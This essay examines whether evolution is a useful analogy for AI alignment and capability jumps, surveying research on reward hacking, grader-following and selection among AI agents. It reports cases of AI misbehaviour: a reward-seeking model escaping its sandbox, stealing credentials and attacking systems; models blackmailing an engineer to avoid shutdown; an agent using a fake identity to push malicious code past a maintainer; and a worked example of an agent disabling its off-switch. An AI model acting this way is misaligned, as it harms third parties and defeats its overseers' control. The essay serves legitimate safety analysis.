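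The harder part is knowing which cases to add. Progress is fastest when developers can already measure the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known failures, including deception and flattery of the user. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tested them against public benchmarks. Their best methods significantly reduced the failures, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents hadn't used and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

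Removing the data that seem to cause a problem is less reliable. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini trained on answers written by another model, its teacher. The Gemini model sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, and also got confused about the date. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both problems, but deleting the prompts didn't. Engels and Nanda conclude that researchers still can't identify which features of the data pass on such behaviours.

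Inspection can fail as well. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, and it couldn't find a single root cause afterwards.

So the objection is a sound criticism of the analogy, since nobody was watching human evolution and correcting it. But developers can only correct a model's problems if they notice them, and they don't always notice them.

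### Reward as a cause and as a goal

Alex Turner raised a different objection in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computations led to it. A program rewarded for reaching a coin may learn to seek coins, or to run right if the coin is always on the right, but it won't necessarily learn to seek the reward itself.

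On this view, a trained system that doesn't want its reward hasn't necessarily failed. Developers of a helpful assistant want it to care about helping people, and they would worry if it cared only about its score. Whether training goes well depends on which goals the rewards strengthen, so the fact that humans don't care about genetic fitness isn't automatically a bad sign for AI.

Turner's point also shows that training can go wrong in two ways. The system may learn some other goal that happened to fit a correct reward, as with the coin. Or the reward may be wrong, so that cheating increases it, and the system may learn to pursue it faithfully. Human evolution can only illustrate the first, because there was no designer whose intentions the "reward" could have misrepresented.

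Sourbut, whose theorem relates selection to gradient steps, treats evolution as a rough starting estimate for this question, to be revised as evidence comes in. Sourbut thinks specific evidence about trained networks will easily override the analogy for detailed predictions, but doubts that we can easily get such evidence in advance. The theorem adds little here, since Sourbut never thought a proof was needed to show that favouring things that achieve X needn't produce things that want X.

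It seems best to treat the analogy as a source of starting estimates, which direct tests can then revise. Suppose one person concludes from the human case that training has a 50% chance of producing unintended goals, and another concludes that the chance is 20%. If two independent tests each give a result that is nine times more likely if training produces such goals than if it doesn't, the first person should move to 99% and the second to 95%. Their disagreement about evolution would then make little difference. The analogy also has a poor record on details. For instance, it gives no reason to choose AdamW over Adam, and parallels that people notice afterwards are weaker evidence than predictions.

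Researchers are now trying to measure directly how training shapes a model's traits, rather than infer it from human evolution. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces "trait selection decomposition", a framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait, such as a misaligned one, more common during reinforcement learning. The framework uses the vocabulary of selection to describe measurements of actual training runs.

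### Models that follow the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model's behaviour comes to depend on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, while the company's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. A model that follows the grader will write compact loops in the first case and ordinary ones in the second. The "grader gap" is the difference between how often the two copies use compact loops, so rates of 80% and 30% would give a gap of 50 points.

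They applied this test to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training. The gaps stayed comparatively small when the documents set other authorities against each other, such as the user and the company's leadership. The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. One open model that others had trained to cheat had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

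The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty, in which a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then can't complete its task without the tool. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on whether the documents said graders reward honesty or completing the task at all costs. What the documents said affected the early checkpoint much less.

This is evidence against a strong reading of Turner's claim, that the system never comes to pursue reward. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that systems don't automatically come to pursue reward, since the early checkpoints showed much less of this behavior. The test also can't distinguish a model that pursues a grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else.

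Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't have aimed at it even if doing so would have helped. Language models, however, are trained on a lot of text about how developers train and grade them. This could make it easier for training to instil the goals that developers intend, because the model already has the relevant concepts. It also makes it easier for a model to aim at satisfying the grader. A model that did so would be pursuing something very close to its training objective, whereas humans did not evolve to pursue genetic fitness.

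### Does cheating in training spread?

Reward hacking, or cheating for a high score, is common in reinforcement learning. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it leads to worse behavior. They told a model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or in documents added to its training, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the models to misbehave on those tests.

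The UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four openly available models and a set of programming problems that had three deliberate loopholes (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). When the prompt described the loopholes but included an instruction not to use them, all four models learned to use them in most settings. When the information came only from documents, two of the four did.

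The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues averaged each model's rate of misaligned answers over six tests. In the runs where the model learned to cheat from documents alone, these averages ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. The 12.8% came mostly from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. It averaged only about 2.4% on the other five. That model's control, which had the same training with the loopholes closed, also drifted slightly towards misalignment. In another version of the experiment, the largest model became significantly less misaligned.

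The documents may have caused some of the effect by themselves. Two of the four models became more misaligned after reading about cheating, before they had received any reward for it. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training two open models on a more varied set of hackable tasks, without such documents. Those models learned to reward hack but did not become egregiously misaligned, which also suggests that the documents contributed to the effect.

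In a larger experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's real training environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation it did so after describing the target as real, even though its instructions had ruled out targets outside the test. The checkpoint that training started from never made an unauthorised attack.

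The same model appeared aligned whenever there was no obvious grader and no high reward for behaving badly, so ordinary tests would have given little warning of the problem. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task.

These experiments support the conclusion of the evolutionary argument, since training did produce something the developers didn't intend. But they give less support to the story about taste and sweeteners. Qi and colleagues' model pursued high scores, in environments faulty enough to reward cheating, rather than acquiring an odd preference that merely went along with high scores in training. The human equivalent would be a person obsessed with having as many children as possible. We can see why rewarding a system for cheating might be dangerous without an analogy to evolution.

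### Blackmail and the reasons behind good behaviour

Anthropic's work on blackmail suggests another source of bad behaviour. In 2025 the company found that, in a fictional scenario, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for this behaviour in Claude 4. Safety training might have accidentally encouraged it, behaviour learned in other training might have generalised to this scenario, or safety training might have failed to cover such situations, so that the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining.

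They concluded that the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the blackmail scenario the model acted on its own with access to tools. The model seems to have treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often does. In one related test, it misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

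Training the model on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in similar scenarios cut the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly three times as much of this data cut the rate to about 1%, but the model did little better on broader tests.

In another dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. This was much less like the test, since the assistant only gave advice and took no action, but it worked just as well with a twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on it also did best on the broader tests. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of such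 documents persisted after later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm.

These results count against the strong conclusion of Yudkowsky and Soares. If nobody could steer how training produces goals, training a model on three million tokens of advice about other people's problems would be unlikely to improve its own conduct. The cause of the blackmail also has no counterpart in evolution, because our ancestors didn't begin by imitating a large collection of stories about human behavior.

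But the results are inconclusive. Direct training didn't carry over to broader tests, which is what we would expect if several different dispositions fit the same examples. Kutasov and colleagues also say they wouldn't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it, such as those Qi and colleagues set up.

Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic about how far such training reaches. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This supports the modest version of the evolutionary argument, in which good behaviour during training doesn't guarantee the intended goals elsewhere. The evidence comes from experience with the models themselves,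 so it doesn't depend on the comparison between training and evolution.

Hubinger has also moved towards this kind of evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted as evhub (2025), he judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. His judgement of current models would be surprising if training almost always produced alien goals, at least in systems of the present size. It is weaker evidence about systems that can recognise tests and work for much longer on their own.

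### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant by a takeover that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge and nobody could stop them.

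According to the reasoning in Field's report, training gives a model an incentive to get a high score, which isn't the same as teaching it to help people, and models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on a public site to complete its task in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second identity, posing as an ordinary user, to argue that the code was acceptable. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano also said models can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

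The forecast is one well-informed person's judgement, and the incident doesn't establish how likely a takeover is. But it does make the analogy with evolution unnecessary. The worry is that graders make mistakes, that training strengthens whatever exploits those mistakes, and that more capable systems will find more of them. Researchers can check each of these claims in a trained model.

In an interview a few days later (summarised in Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models. But he didn't think any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

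## Does human history predict a sudden jump in AI capability?

Human history shows that progress can speed up enormously when the results of a fast kind of learning are no longer lost. It predicts a sudden jump in AI capability only if AI development has a similar loss that someone could remove. Ordinary training loses little, but language models forget most of what they work out in use, and they have begun to help build their successors. A jump is therefore possible, though AI research provides better evidence about it than human prehistory does.

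### The sharp left turn

Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce brains like ours. People then went from stone tools to spacecraft with very little further change to their brains, and without generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, calls this the one real example we have of intelligence developing, and points out that humans now fly much faster and higher than other animals, and carry much more.

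In this argument, gradient training plays the role of natural selection. It slowly builds a network until the network can work things out for itself, and from then on the network gains abilities much faster than gradient steps could have added them. Soares expects such a system to master fields like physics and bioengineering without being trained specifically for its most skilled feats, and calls the change a "sharp left turn".

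Soares also predicts that the system's good behaviour won't keep up with its abilities, much as people's behaviour led less reliably to reproductive success once they had contraception. He argues that training on many different tasks reinforces the same habits of accurate thinking, but that nothing in training pushes the system as strongly towards the goals its developers intend.

Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, is one way the turn could happen, but it isn't required. Humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. Soares also mentions the objection that culture explains the human case, but declines to argue the point.

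### Billions of lessons lost at death

Pope (2023) makes that objection in detail in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Animals learn throughout their lives, through many billions of small changes in their brains, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Their offspring inherit their genes, but selection changes the mix of genes only slightly in each generation. Through culture, humans passed on part of what they learned, so each generation could start from better material than the last.

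Pope gives a rough estimate of the effect. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection makes one. If only a ten-thousandth of that learning entered the culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. The estimate treats one update of a brain as equal to one generation of selection, and nobody knows how to make that comparison properly. Even if the estimate is too high by a factor of a thousand, culture would advance about a hundred times faster than genes.

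On this account, human capability jumped when the results of learning began to accumulate. Brains had already been fast learners for a very long time and did not suddenly become much better at it.

AI training has no comparable loss to remove, because each SGD step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. Developers do run a slower search over network designs and training settings, but they put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than millions of tiny models that they then delete. OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power.

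Developers usually start each new model from random parameters, but Pope argues that each leading model uses far more computing power than the one before. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used about 11% as much as the new one, so even perfect reuse would save little computing power.

To get a sharp left turn for the same reasons as in human evolution, Pope says, a developer would have to do three things:

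1. Deliberately create an inner learner whose own training objective makes no mention of human values or objectives.
2. Give that inner learner billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process that shapes it.
3. Let it run freely, without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

Pope compares this to fitting a car with landmines for hubcaps. It would be a bad idea even for a developer who cared only about capability, because dividing resources so unevenly is inefficient. In one well-known method with an inner and an outer loop, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times more computing power than the outer loop. Later researchers removed nearly all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

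Pope still thinks AI could advance quickly in two other ways. AIs could contribute to AI research or seek out new training data that give them useful abilities. He expects neither to produce as large a jump as culture did, and thinks developers could study both in existing systems. He also expects alignment methods to survive such advances. He lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicts that none of the 88 possible pairs would interfere disastrously. Testing these pairs would be useful, and he urges people to do it. But the advances on his list are ordinary ones, such as better training schedules, while Soares worries about a much bigger change.

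Pope's case against predicting a sudden jump in AI capability from human history is much better than his general claim about evolution. He says elsewhere that inferring things about machine learning from biological evolution is only slightly less absurd than inferring things about cheesy humour from dairy products. That goes too far, since some mathematical results hold for both evolution and machine learning.

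### Does an explained jump still count as evidence?

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, which prompted several replies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects to all three conditions in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He argues that an inner learner would be just as dangerous if nobody had created it deliberately. It would need only enough optimisation power to be better at whatever matters, not billions of times more. The outer process could also supervise it and still fail to control it. For example, natural selection has always acted on culture, as when celibate religious communities limited their own size, yet modern cultures have still moved far from maximising reproduction.

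Pope answered that he had listed the conditions for a jump with the same causes as the human one, not for every dangerous inner learner. This is a fair reading of his essay, but it narrows his conclusion, because a jump could still have other causes.

Mowshowitz thinks one of the others, AIs that do AI research, is close to the human case anyway, because they would resemble humans who work out how to teach other humans. If an AI could match a human researcher, and developers ran many fast copies of it, progress might speed up by orders of magnitude. The change might take years, but that would still be sudden compared with the millennia between agriculture and industry, or the centuries between industry and the information age. Pope responded that a sharp left turn requires both fast progress and a breakdown of existing alignment at the same time. The two agree that progress could become fast,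 but disagree about how fast and how dangerous it would be.

They also disagree about what counts as evidence. Mowshowitz argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, everyone would find that reassuring, so the actual history must be at least a little worrying. Pope replies that the human jump is evidence of a general tendency towards such jumps only if it would have been unlikely without that tendency, and that the loss of learning at death made the jump almost inevitable.

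Both points are correct. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a general tendency exists which would have made the human jump certain. If the jump had a 90% chance of happening even without the tendency, seeing it should raise that estimate only to about 22%. If the jump had only a 10% chance without the tendency, the estimate should rise to about 71%. The human example is therefore weak evidence for the tendency if Pope has explained the jump correctly, and could be strong evidence if he hasn't.

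### Was culture really the missing piece?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* that he hasn't. Many animals pass on information without genes. Their young imitate them, and beavers leave dams that shape their offspring's surroundings. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. These neurons might support a great deal of learning by imitation. If such channels were already available and using them offered a huge gain, it would be surprising if animals had not evolved to do so.

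Kulveit suggests that an earlier change, such as the use of fire, symbolic language or better cooperation, may have made it worthwhile to pass on more knowledge. Comparing people with chimpanzees today can't settle this, just as comparing chihuahuas with wolves doesn't show that the ancestors of chihuahuas were unusually loyal or harmless. Culture may also be a search process itself, one that runs across many brains and outlasts them. In that case, our ancestors may have found a particular trick by chance, and AI systems might do so too.

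Pope answered that the other channels had reached their limits. They gave each generation a fixed advantage over what its genes provided, but human culture could keep growing, so brains' much faster learning began to affect the rate of progress. Pope added that he didn't need to explain why only humans managed this, because other conditions may also have been necessary, so long as the wasted learning was one of them. Kulveit objected that the animals' channels seemed to have unused capacity, and that an argument covering any wasted resource would be too vague to apply to AI.

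Suppose each generation learns 100 new facts and passes on a fixed fraction of everything it knows. If it passes on half, inherited knowledge levels off at 100 facts. At 90% it levels off at 900, and at 99% at 9,900. If each generation passes on everything, inherited knowledge keeps growing by 100 facts per generation.

At the lower fractions, a species can have some culture forever without making progress, as with Pope's saturated channels. But going from 90% to 99% multiplies the stock elevenfold, so a modest improvement in memory or language could have had a very large effect, which is closer to Kulveit's picture. A commenter on Kulveit's post describes a similar critical point, at which a species passes on enough new knowledge to outweigh what it loses through death, and argues that only symbolic language made this possible.

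Another commenter claims that Neanderthal stone tools didn't advance at all in 500,000 years. That is probably too strong, but a long plateau would fit the calculation.

The timing of the human jump is a problem for both sides. According to a third comment, *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago with only a moderate advantage over its relatives. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, independently in six places, and writing about 6,000 years ago. If farming was the turning point, it came about 14,000 generations after modern humans appeared. That makes the jump look much less sudden and suggests that being able to pass on knowledge wasn't enough to start rapid progress. Kulveit seems right that nobody understands the human case well enough to rule out a jump in AI, but for the same reason it is a poor basis for predicting one.

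### Forgetting in language models

Pope's claim that AI training loses very little is about SGD. A trained language model also learns in context, from the text it is given, and normally loses that learning when the conversation ends. Kulveit gives the example of explaining something new to GPT-4 and then opening a new chat, where the model no longer has the explanation. Pope describes a similar loss when an animal dies.

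The table compares several pairs of slow and fast processes. What matters for a jump is the last column.

| Case | Slow process | Fast process | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most animals | Selection on genes | Learning during a lifetime | Very little |
| Humans | Selection on genes | Learning during a lifetime | Whatever culture passes on |
| Training a network | Developers' choices of design and settings | SGD | The trained parameters |
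| A model working on a task | SGD | Reasoning and learning from the text | Nothing, unless someone saves it or trains on it |
| A model that keeps notes | SGD | Reasoning and learning from the text | The notes |
| AI that helps train its successors | A series of new models | The AI's research | Code, data and methods |

This matters more now than in 2023, because newer models can reason at great length before answering. A thousand attempts of a million tokens each would be a billion small steps between two updates of the parameters. That seems to recreate the arrangement that Pope said no sensible developer would create.

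The resemblance is only partial. A reasoning model starts each task with what it learned from human writing, whereas a newborn animal starts with almost none of its parents' knowledge. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen the particular reasoning that led to a good answer, while selection can't copy what an animal learned into its genes. Training therefore already keeps some of what a model works out during a task, so a better memory would prevent less learning from being lost than culture did.

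After training, a model may hold millions of conversations and keep nothing from them. A developer could let it keep useful discoveries and share them among its copies. How much this helped would depend on how reliably the system could tell good ideas from bad ones, since mistakes would also build up in its notes. Rapid accumulation therefore seems most likely where ideas are easy to check. A computer can check a mathematical proof, for example, but there's no such check for a business plan or a theory of ethics.

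### Evidence from 2026

AI's contribution to AI research is the easiest part of the argument to observe. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, with people still involved, but it found no significant end-to-end acceleration.

If AI makes half of the work on a project 100 times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same amount, the project goes about nine times as fast, and at 99% it goes about 50 times as fast. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks, so steady progress while people are still needed is only weak evidence against a later jump.

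Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview with the Financial Times on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains and faster releases (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). AI systems now help researchers design networks, generate training data and debug the next models. The company released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu said that people would keep overseeing the process, and didn't claim that it runs by itself.

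The interview doesn't necessarily contradict the report. AI could be helping a lot while overall progress stays steady, if each new gain takes more work than the last. AI's help may also have become more important in the weeks between the report and the interview. The release schedule alone doesn't settle the question, because the four models offered different trade-offs between speed and depth rather than successive leaps.

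In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's Argon scored 53 on an independent index of model intelligence, 23 points above the company's previous model outside its smaller Flash range. That was a large jump for Google, but it didn't raise the best available score, because Google had only caught up with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which also scored 53.

In experiments by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, AI agents outdid human researchers at correcting known failures in models. This is better evidence for Mowshowitz's side. Public benchmarks made ideas easy to test, and one would expect AI research to speed up first where ideas are easy to test. The agents were working on alignment, so alignment needn't fall behind as research speeds up, at least for problems that people already know how to measure.

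### A fast learner inside a slow one

None of this depends on whether SGD is Darwinian. Suppose a factory improves its robots' design a little every month and erases their memories every night. The robots could improve much faster once the factory stopped erasing their memories, whether its engineers chose the best of several random designs or calculated a gradient.

Darwinian selection isn't enough to produce such a jump either. Bacteria have evolved by natural selection for billions of years without one, because a bacterium learns very little during its life that would be worth passing on.

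The argument depends on the premise that a fast learner exists inside a slow process and is losing most of what it learns. Developers can test this directly for an AI system. They could let one copy of a model keep its notes for a month, make another start afresh every day, and compare how much each improves.

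## Which risk arguments need real reproduction and competition?

The claim that AI systems will become selfish because selfish ones spread requires real reproduction and competition. Warnings about flawed scores, unintended goals and resistance to shutdown don't, because they could apply to a single network that nobody ever copies. The claim about selfishness may still be true, since people copy, alter and discard trained models all the time. Whether it is true depends on those models and the people who choose among them, not on the steps of SGD.

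### Selfish systems in a market

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) of the Center for AI Safety applies Lewontin's three conditions to AI agents, which are systems that act on their own to complete tasks. Companies will use many different agents. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code, data and parameters, and agents can imitate one another. Some kinds will spread faster than others as customers adopt them and competitors imitate them. Hendrycks concludes that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and will tend to favour selfish systems.

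He calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies may copy it. An agent could also spread by merely appearing useful, or by becoming so entangled in a company's operations that nobody dares to remove it.

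Even a small advantage can compound. If 1% of agents have the weaker rule and their numbers grow 20% faster each year than everyone else's, they will make up about half of all agents after 25 years.

The population in this argument consists of whole models and agents, and the selection happens in a market. The argument would work just as well if engineers wrote every agent by hand. Hendrycks's own examples include web browsers, which were not trained by gradient descent. Chrome spread, Internet Explorer fell out of use, and Microsoft's next browser used the same underlying technology as Chrome.

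Hendrycks uses the Price equation to show that Darwinian reasoning applies outside biology. Such reasoning does apply there, but the equation can't predict which traits will spread. If customers preferred agents that never broke the law, law-abiding agents would become more common, and the equation would fit that equally well. The alarming conclusion therefore also requires the premise that harmful traits help AI systems spread.

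Hendrycks also considers whether the things that make animals cooperate would protect people from AI, and mostly doubts it. Reciprocity works only while people have something to offer in return. Kin selection favours helping a relative when *rB* > *C*, where *B* is the benefit to the relative, *C* is what the helper loses and *r* is how closely they are related. Exact copies of an agent have an *r* of 1, so an agent that gave itself up to save two copies would be helping its information to spread. People have no such relationship with AI. Hendrycks points out that we are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't like AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

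### What the loss leaves out

An ordinary training run doesn't exert these pressures. In pretraining, the loss depends only on the network's predictions for the training text. Suppose two networks make identical predictions on all of that text, but one would also copy itself to another server if it got the chance. Their losses are equal, so the loss doesn't favour either.

A network can't gain by outliving rivals, because it has none, or by helping its kin, because the loss contains no term for other networks' performance.

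Weights that served only to spread the network would tend to shrink toward zero. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a typical weight-decay setting of 0.1, AdamW shrinks an unused weight by 0.003% per step, or about 95% over 100,000 steps.

A trained network may still be able to copy itself. A model that has learned to manage servers for its users has most of the necessary skills, and it might use them in a situation that its training never covered. But the ability would be a by-product of other skills, without the generations of refinement that made viruses so good at spreading.

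Some kinds of reinforcement learning come closer to rewarding survival or rivalry. In self-play, a program can get more reward by damaging its opponent. In other tasks, a program may get more reward if it keeps running until the task is finished. In both cases, though, the reward leads to a gradient step and doesn't produce more offspring.

### Two routes to self-preservation

AI systems could come to resist shutdown because people kept copying the ones that were hard to shut down. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, half of which are hard to remove because other software depends on them. Each month, managers delete 10% of the easy ones and 2% of the hard ones, and replace them with copies of randomly chosen survivors. After two years, about 89% of the agents are hard to remove, even if none of them wants to survive or knows it can be deleted.

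An agent could also resist shutdown because it plans ahead. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for finishing a task and nothing otherwise, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.8. If it disables the switch, and the effort reduces its reward by 0.05, its expected reward is 0.95. An agent that only maximizes expected reward will disable the switch, even though it has no rivals, ancestors or offspring. Staying in operation and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

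Only the case of the company with 1,000 agents requires Darwinian selection. The two routes also lead to different behaviour. The planning agent protects itself only as far as this helps with its task, so it might well shut itself down if asked to free up memory on a crowded computer. Selection can produce a tendency towards self-protection that persists whatever the task is.

But selection doesn't always favour self-preservation. Hendrycks notes that an agent may spread its information better by giving resources to its offspring, or by sacrificing itself for them. He therefore uses the term "fitness convergence" instead of "instrumental convergence". He thinks his account is more robust than earlier ones, which often relied on some flaw in training. But his account assumes that the market will reward harmful traits, which isn't certain either.

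The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts the instrumental argument. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that the goals of digital systems are narrow and come without any sense of self, and that a language model does nothing until someone asks it to. This is a fair warning against assuming that AI will have animal drives. However, the calculation with the switch only requires an agent that plans and counts nothing but the reward, even if it has no drives, and people now give agents tasks that take hours or days.

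A single model's resistance to shutdown is poor evidence of selection. The models that blackmailed an engineer in Anthropic's fictional scenario seem to have been continuing a familiar kind of story, which is neither of the two routes. To show that selection caused the resistance, researchers would have to find that resistant systems left more copies than others and that the copies inherited the resistance.

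### Breeding for docility

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's broad definition of selection and then draws conclusions that fit only blind selection. In the wild, an animal that protects itself and secures food usually leaves more offspring. Under domestication, the breeder decides which animals reproduce, so an aggressive dog can be killed or kept from breeding.

Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats barely count as domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI models easily count, because developers decide which models to build and release. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself and competing in the wild. Developers also have reasons to weed out any models that seem deceitful or power-seeking.

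Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, because their traits depend on what their breeders want. Breeders have selected some dogs for viciousness, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

Boudry and Friederich consider it technically correct but pointless to describe harmless breeding in selfish terms. One could say that a cocker spaniel's genes use floppy ears to manipulate people into copying them, but the breeders' taste already explains the ears. The example also exposes a weakness in Hendrycks's definition. If anything that helps a system spread counts as selfish, then a patient, honest assistant that customers love is selfish too, but not in an alarming way.

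Competition doesn't necessarily make products more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, under strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well. They reply that farmers bred plants for thousands of years without understanding inheritance. But they also mention that some of the potatoes farmers bred turned out to be poisonous, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

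Hendrycks had already answered the breeding objection in an appendix. He argues that people who select AI systems often have little choice, because a company that insists on a safer but less capable agent may lose to one that doesn't. Even if some developers breed unselfish agents, others can build selfish ones that outcompete them. And once people depend on a system, it may be too late to select against it. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development is already natural selection.

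The two sides could agree on a simple condition. Suppose the number of agents with a harmful trait grows faster than the number of others by a fraction *a* each year, and inspectors find and withdraw a fraction *d* of them. The trait becomes more common only if

$$(1+a)(1-d) > 1$$

In the example with the weaker rule about breaking the law, *a* was 0.2, so inspectors would have to catch more than a sixth of those agents each year to reverse the trend. Everyone notices when an aircraft crashes, so *d* is high for unsafe aircraft. It may be much lower for an assistant that flatters its users or hides its mistakes. Much of the disagreement is about the size of *a* and *d*, which neither paper measures.

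A clever agent might reduce *d* by hiding the trait from inspectors. Boudry and Friederich correctly answer that an agent would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so hiding can't explain how selfishness evolves. But an unintended goal can arise in ordinary training, as with the program that ran right instead of seeking the coin, and a more capable agent might hide such a goal because discovery would stop the agent from achieving it. Boudry and Friederich don't rule out catastrophes of this sort, only that they would be Darwinian.

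Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money, they would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed in the wild. Blind selection could then produce systems that resisted any attempt to switch them off. Even so, Boudry and Friederich suspect that very intelligent systems would plan their own successors instead of leaving their design to chance.

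### Evolvable AI

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think this case may be close. In *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2026, they consider AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which whatever happens to spread counts as successful.

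Their evidence about ecosystems comes partly from Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Small programs in Tierra copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and Ray gave them no other goal. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, parasites evolved that left out the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from their neighbours. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, but cheats invaded them.

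These programs were far simpler than any language model, so cheating doesn't require intelligence. Similarly, the rabies virus changes the behaviour of much cleverer animals in ways that help it spread. Müller and colleagues therefore think evolvable AI could become dangerous well before AI matches human abilities.

They also expect it to evolve faster than living things. An AI system can pass on what it has learned, combine parts of different models and look up useful code, whereas most living things depend largely on random mutations. Bacteria have a similar shortcut, since one strain can pick up a resistance gene from another. But AI systems still depend on people to keep them running, and developers' policies still prevent open-ended evolution outside closed test environments.

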